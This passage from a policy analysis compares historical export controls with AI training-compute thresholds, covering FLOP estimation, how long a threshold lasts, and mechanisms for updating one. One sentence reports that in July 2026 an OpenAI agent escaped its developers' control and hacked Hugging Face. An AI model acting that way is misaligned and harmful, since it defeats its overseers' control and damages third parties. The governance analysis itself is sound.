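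AFSA finds better evidence in how hard Moscow lobbied against the controls. The spying can be read the same way, since the KGB would have needed fewer agents if Soviet factories could have bought the technology openly. CoCom most likely slowed the Soviet Union somewhat, and the Soviet economy wasted much of the technology it did get. China is much better at using what it obtains. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, unable to buy the best machines, produced advanced chips on older ones, though fewer of the chips worked.

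### Lewis's list of failures

James Lewis, a former US official, thinks technology access controls have mostly failed. *H200* lists six examples: machine tools, satellites, encryption, computer chips, imaging satellites and drones. He argues that in each case the United States gave up a chance to lead the world market and did little to hold back its opponents.

The list is useful but overstates the damage. Computer chips fit it well, because buyers could combine machines below the threshold. Encryption partly fits, since Brokat took European customers from American companies. Satellites fit less well, because American makers had recovered their market share before the relaxed rules took effect. Lewis also claims, without giving figures, that tighter controls drove American machine tool companies out of business. Those companies were losing customers at home to Japanese manufacturers in the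 same years, which export controls can't explain.

A broader problem is that Lewis counts a rival's later success as proof that the control failed. China would probably have supported its own rockets and chips in any case, so the question is how much sooner it would have succeeded with free access to American ones. Liu and colleagues come closest to answering it, and their results support only half of Lewis's argument. They found that the 2007 rule stimulated Chinese innovation but also deprived Chinese firms of goods they could not easily replace, an effect for which Lewis gives controls little credit.

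Kevin Wolf, who led the satellite reform at Commerce, offered a way to reconcile the two in his *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Wolf, 2024). He said that controls imposed by the United States alone almost always work at first if American companies dominate the market, but become less effective as foreign manufacturers learn to do without American parts and software. Controls shared by all the producing countries last longer because buyers have no other suppliers.

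Lind and Mastanduno accept most of this but disagree with Wolf's remedy, a new body through which allies would agree on controls. They think a formal group would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and China, and that some would refuse to join. The evidence so far suggests that informal cooperation is possible but hard to get. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chip-making machines in 2023, and War on the Rocks notes that neither named China as the target. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress".

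### Controls that have lasted

The seven cases were bound to make controls look temporary, because the government loosened the control in each one. Foreign supply was present in some form in almost all of them, but that would explain little if it were just as common among controls that have survived, such as those on uranium enrichment, jet-engine know-how and the most advanced chip-making machines.

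Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so exporting countries have coordinated their nuclear sales since they set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. The group loosened its rules in 2008 to allow sales of reactors and fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2011 it tightened the conditions for selling enrichment technology. This control survived even though several countries could supply the technology, because their governments mostly did not want to sell it.

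Lewis concedes one success, jet engines, and credits the controls' focus on the knowledge needed to build the parts as well as the parts themselves. The difficult skills include casting turbine blades that stay strong in gas hotter than their melting point. Russia sold China complete fighter engines for years, but Chinese engineers still needed decades to make reliable ones. In 1976, a Pentagon panel had recommended controlling this kind of knowledge, arguing that it mattered more than finished products. But Lind and Mastanduno show that the advice also made the control lists longer, because the same knowledge often serves civilian and military purposes.

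The most advanced chip-making machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it has not delivered one to China. The machines are enormous and customers rely on ASML for maintenance and software, so its engineers know where they are, as Cray's engineers did with supercomputers in the 1980s. Controls on less advanced machines were less effective. The United States announced its restrictions before its allies announced theirs, and Chinese firms stockpiled equipment in the interval.

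All three controls cover the means of making something that most customers can buy in finished form. A power company wants fuel, an airline wants engines and a phone maker wants chips. Few of these companies have reason to lobby for access to a centrifuge, a blade-casting process or a lithography machine. There are also few sellers, and their governments have their own reasons to restrict sales. By contrast, the computers, encryption software and satellites of the 1990s were finished products. Each had many customers and at least one capable supplier that was outside American control or soon would be.

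A control can last without working well. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments kept their controls despite these leaks, probably because the possible harm was so great and obvious that even an imperfect control seemed worth keeping.

AI chips show that favourable conditions are not enough to keep a control in place either. Their supply is about as concentrated as that of any product in the seven cases, yet the President loosened the control because he wanted something in return. Concentrated supply lets a government keep a control, but it also makes the control more valuable in a negotiation.

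### Armed drones as a check

The rules on armed drones were not among the seven cases, so they can be used to check whether the same drivers appear elsewhere. This is only a partial test of the pattern, because these rules loosened too and therefore can't correct the selection problem.

In 1987 the United States and its allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members promised to refuse almost all exports of systems that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper exceeded both limits. In July 2020, after two years of trying to persuade other members to change the rules, the Trump administration decided to treat drones that flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as part of a less restricted category. In September 2025 the State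 Department went further and began reviewing such drones as military aircraft instead of missiles. Saudi Arabia was hoping to buy more than 100 Reapers at the time.

Most of the familiar drivers are present in the drone case. Manufacturers had wanted the change for years, and the White House said in 2020 that the old standards hurt American industry and helped countries outside the agreement. Buyers also had a foreign supplier, since China had already sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. As with the H200, officials kept the written threshold but changed how they applied it. They did not argue that anyone had found a defence against armed drones or that the drones had become less dangerous. Arms control groups and some Democratic senators objected.

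The control also helped create some of its competition, though less than Lewis suggests. Turkey developed its own drones after the United States refused to sell it armed ones, and its Bayraktar TB2 became a successful export. But Israel, which Lewis also counts as a rival created by American refusals, was already using its own drones in combat in 1982. The TB2 is also much smaller than the Reaper. It carries about 150 kilograms, less than a tenth of the Reaper's load, so it would probably have failed a strict test of comparable quality.

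Unlike with satellites and AI chips, no government has reversed the relaxation of drone controls. The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy when it took office. The likely buyers were partners such as Saudi Arabia, so objections centred on human rights and the war in Yemen, and there were no reports of a particular American company helping China or Russia.

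## What the record implies for AI compute thresholds

Like the supercomputer export limits of the 1990s, some AI rules apply above a set amount of computing, in this case the amount used to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California and New York use 10^26. These rules require developers to test and report on their models but don't stop anyone from building one, so cheaper computing weakens them less than it weakened the export limits. Even so, the European threshold already looks dated. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 50 times as much computing.

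### What the thresholds count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity in use.

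The other method starts from the model's size and its training data. A standard language model needs about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 operations.

The two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it roughly without seeing how the model works. The figure also tracks cost, so small developers fall outside the rules. Heim and Koessler's earlier *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the figure's use in regulation as an "initial filter", a low-effort way to choose which models deserve a closer look.

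| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, safety tests, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| AI Diffusion Rule, control on model weights | 10^26 | Export licence | Repealed, never enforced |
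| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Published safety plans, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | In force from January 2027 |

In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The law then presumes that the model is about as capable as the most advanced ones and may pose a "systemic risk", so the extra duties apply. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold.

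The duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

California added a size test that singles out "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York first planned to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but its final law follows California's definitions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a law that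 Illinois has also passed on the most advanced models.

Congress could override the state thresholds for reasons unrelated to the danger. A House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a later Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models.

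### Denying access and triggering duties

A threshold that denies access, like those on computers in the 1990s, loses its purpose once dealers everywhere sell what it covers. A threshold that only triggers duties can still work then, because the regulator has to find the developer and make it do the required tests, not keep the model from buyers. Foreign supply also matters less, because a Chinese company that sells its model in Europe has the same duties as an American one.

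Duties become a problem when they apply to too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By the forecast, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would only about halve the number of models covered, which limits how much it would help the unit.

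Either kind of threshold can also become too high if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. A dangerous model below a denial threshold can spread without restriction, and one below a duty threshold doesn't automatically have to be tested, though in Europe the Commission could still designate it.

Some researchers want a treaty that would ban the largest training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which give numerical limits. Their bans start at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 operations. Three of the four would also require licensing or monitoring from a lower level, between 10^22 and 10^25. Grok 4's training has already exceeded the two lowest bans' limits. Those limits may be deliberate, since a treaty meant to halt progress has to set its limit near or below the size of current runs. But governments would then have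 to stop companies from repeating what they have already done.

### The Stanford premises applied to AI

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on supercomputers make sense only if an important use requires the computing power, an actor of concern could pursue that use, and governments can control the supply. All three premises apply to AI, but some fit better than others.

More computing generally produces more capable models, so new dangers probably appear first in models from the largest training runs. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups and researchers told EU leaders in November 2026 that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous hacking abilities that year. But the computing needed to produce a dangerous ability may soon fall. Published estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggest that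 the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 5 × 10^26 operations to produce would take 10^25 about three to four years later.

The second premise is easy to meet. The Stanford study examined governments that might use computers for weapons, whereas an AI developer can cause harm without meaning to. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its developers' control hacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models. For a duty threshold, the relevant actor is any company that can train such a model, and there are plainly several.

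How easily a training run can be controlled depends on how many chips it needs. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and a reasonable guess is that a developer can use 40% of that speed in practice. On those assumptions, the two thresholds translate as follows.

| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed to finish in 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Time on 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days |
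| Time in the largest known data centre | Under 5 hours | 2 days |

The last row uses Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The middle row is relevant to China, where several internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. H200s have the same processing power as H100s, so each company could reach the European threshold in about a month. It is therefore too late for a government to deny China models of that size, although a run of 10^26 operations would still take one of these companies most of a year. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 290,000 chips for 100 days, which would be very hard to hide.

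A threshold meant to deny access would therefore probably have to start between 10^26 and 10^27 today. The Stanford method also needs an upper bound, the least computing that a dangerous use requires, and nobody has measured this for AI. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between a model's abilities and the risk to society "poorly understood". If the upper bound is falling as algorithms improve while the lower bound rises with chip sales, the range between them could close quickly.

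### How long a threshold lasts

The formula derived from the Stanford study gives the life of a threshold as *t* = *d* × log2(*T*/*c*), where *T* is the threshold, *c* is what people can do today and *d* is the time it takes *c* to double. Suppose a mid-sized developer can afford 10^25 operations today and this amount doubles every six months. It will pass 10^26 after

6 × log2(10) = 6 × 3.32 ≈ 20 months.

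Better chips alone would not get this developer there so soon. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, so the developer would also have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year. The next table shows how much the answer depends on spending.

| What *c* describes | Doubling time | From 10^25 to 10^26 |
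|---|---|---|
| The mid-sized developer above | 6 months | 20 months |
| The largest training runs | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| A developer whose budget never grows | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |

The figure for the largest runs may not hold. Those runs have grown fivefold a year, while the total computing power sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year, and a single run can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which developers may not be able to extend much after 2027. If that third disappeared and nothing replaced it, tenfold growth would take about 26 months.

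**Better algorithms** shorten these times if the aim is to catch models of a certain ability. With the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months, the mid-sized developer could match today's 10^26 model in 10 to 11 months, and the developer with a fixed budget could do so in 15 to 19 months. Both would still record less than 4 × 10^25 of training compute, well below the American threshold. These estimates describe average progress. Erben and colleagues warn that progress at the largest scale is too expensive to measure properly, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

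The computing done when a model is used further weakens the link between training and ability. A model can often solve a harder problem if it works longer or tries several answers, and none of that computing counts toward the thresholds. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that about four times as much computing goes into running models as into training them, and recommends including the computing used to run models in any measure of performance.

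That would remove one of the main advantages of training compute, which is that the developer knows the figure before release. How much compute a model uses after release depends on its customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor or limit models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already operate, but none would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. The export rule of November 2026 avoids part of the problem because it is based on a data centre's capacity rather than a model's training.

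**Rented data centres** affect controls that deny access to chips much more than rules that impose duties on developers. A developer that rents its chips still has to report its model under European law, and the data centre's owner can also provide information about the size of the training run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do, and keeping a register of large computing clusters. They doubt that the EU can legally require this yet, and expect cloud companies to resist to protect client confidentiality.

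If the aim is to deny access, the amount of computing a customer can rent without a licence matters. The November 2026 rule lets Chinese companies rent the equivalent of up to about 760 H200s abroad without one. At the same assumed 40% utilisation, that many chips would complete 10^25 operations in just under 13 months.

**Openly released models** can make a denial threshold obsolete in a single day. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without training anything. Adapting it to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In the formula, *c* jumps to 10^26 for everybody. Duties are more robust because the developer can still do the tests before publishing, but regulators can't recall the model if the tests missed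 something.

### How far the supercomputer comparison goes

AI developers get their computing power by joining many chips, as buyers did with clusters of ordinary computers under the 1990s controls. The computer threshold doubled every 15.8 months on average between 1995 and 2002, whereas a threshold that kept pace with the largest AI training runs would have to double every 5.2 months.

A FLOP count is also as crude a measure as MTOPS was, because it ignores how well the developer used each operation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

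The supply of computing is different, however. Only a few companies can design or make the best AI chips. Very large clusters are rare, although the chips are not, since one data centre can hold more than a million. The biggest clusters take about two years to build and draw as much electricity as a city. Governments will find them easier to track than workstations sold through dealers.

Demand for computing also differs. Designing the F-22 took a fixed amount, whereas AI developers keep using more. Erben and colleagues note that developers have mostly used the computing saved by better algorithms to build larger models. A threshold near the top of the range developers use therefore still separates a few companies from everyone else, as long as regulators keep raising it.

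How much these differences matter depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want early warning of what the most advanced models can do, they need to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, and the supercomputer record is not a strong argument against doing so. If they want to contain a particular danger, such as a model that can help make a biological weapon, they have to lower the threshold as that ability comes to require less compute. In that case the old pattern applies almost unchanged, and the growing number of developers who could build such a model would eventually make the control ineffective.

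Erben and colleagues choose the first aim. They recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and handling older abilities by other means, because lowering the threshold would catch large numbers of harmless models. That seems sensible for a testing rule, but a model that was alarming at the frontier in 2026 may be just as dangerous in 2029, when a small company can train one like it and no longer has to tell anyone.

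### Ways to update a threshold

Governments have tried several ways to loosen a control as circumstances change.

| Method | Precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Yearly check of foreign pictures of Israel, promised in 2006 | Apparently one review in ten years |
| Standing committee | NIH's committee on recombinant DNA | 13 sets of changes from 1979 to 1982 |
| Expiry unless renewed | Temporary conditions on imaging satellites | 39 removed after three years |
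| Automatic indexing | Formula for computer thresholds | The Pentagon refused it in 1999 |
| Tie to foreign supply | Foreign availability assessments | Nine of 35 finished by July 1987 |
| Tested defence | GPS | The signal improved once jamming worked |

California has chosen regular review. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions in the law. The department can only recommend, so the threshold stays where it is unless the legislature acts. A year is also a long time between reviews, because at the current rate the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold in that time.

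The European Commission has more freedom because it can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned in July 2025 to brief member states that September on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest the classification.

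Support from people with no commercial motive is better evidence that a change is sound than a request from industry. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. In September Ansari still listed 10^25 as the figure in force.

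The delay resembles the one in relaxing limits on satellite images of Israel. An expiry date would make relaxation the default. For example, a law could raise the threshold tenfold on a fixed date unless the regulator published its reasons for keeping the existing one. But an understaffed agency might then let a useful rule lapse without looking at the evidence.

Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year but lean towards a standing body of experts that could act at any time. It would build up knowledge that an occasional review can't, much as NIH's committee did. However, companies would have less warning of changes and might time their disclosures to influence the body's decisions, as they also might if review dates were predictable.

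**Automatic indexing** would remove most of the delay. Erben and colleagues consider one version that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would currently mean 5 × 10^25. This fits the European law quite well, because the law defines the models it targets by comparison with the most advanced ones. But a leading company could influence the threshold by disclosing a larger run or keeping it secret, and smaller developers would find it hard to plan. Tying the threshold to the long-term trend instead would reduce both problems. The Asia Society describes a similar sliding scale for chips, which would let companies sell more powerful products as the best ones improve.

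Indexing a compute threshold also loosens controls faster than the rise in the threshold alone, because algorithms improve too. If the threshold rises fivefold a year and algorithms become three to four times as efficient, the best exempt model improves each year as much as it would with 15 to 20 times the compute. The Pentagon's caution about automatic formulas in 1999 seems at least as reasonable for AI.

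A **tie to foreign supply** suits export denials much better than duties such as testing. If a comparable model is free to download from a Chinese company, refusing to export an American one achieves little. Knowing whether the American model is dangerous is still useful, so a foreign rival is a poor reason to stop testing. Such a tie could follow the 2020 imagery rule by including deadlines and a definition of what counts as comparable. Training compute would be a weak basis for the comparison, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability.

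Loosening a threshold after testing a defence is attractive in principle but would be hard to do for AI. Erben and colleagues accept that a model may stop being risky when society has learned to withstand it or when other AI models help defend against it, and that this could justify a higher threshold. But unlike GPS jamming, defences against AI misuse depend on software companies, hospitals, banks and many others, so no agency could easily certify that they are all ready.

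A general compute threshold also covers every danger at once. Better software security would not protect anyone from a model that helps make a biological virus, so it would not justify exempting models from tests for both hacking and biological risks. Tested defences make more sense as a condition for dropping one specific requirement, such as a limit on a model's hacking abilities, than for raising the threshold.

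*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a related bargain in which exporters get easier access to foreign markets if their chips carry security features such as location checks. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS had already made one type of approval depend on the buyer's ability to show that chips had not left the country. Such conditions make a control easier to enforce but, unlike jamming, do not make misuse less harmful.

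The testing rules could also produce the kind of evidence that led to looser recombinant DNA guidelines. Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold if evaluations consistently find little risk in the models just above it. That requires reliable evaluations, but the most demanding European duties currently depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. The November 2026 letter to EU leaders asked for the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. That month the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had.
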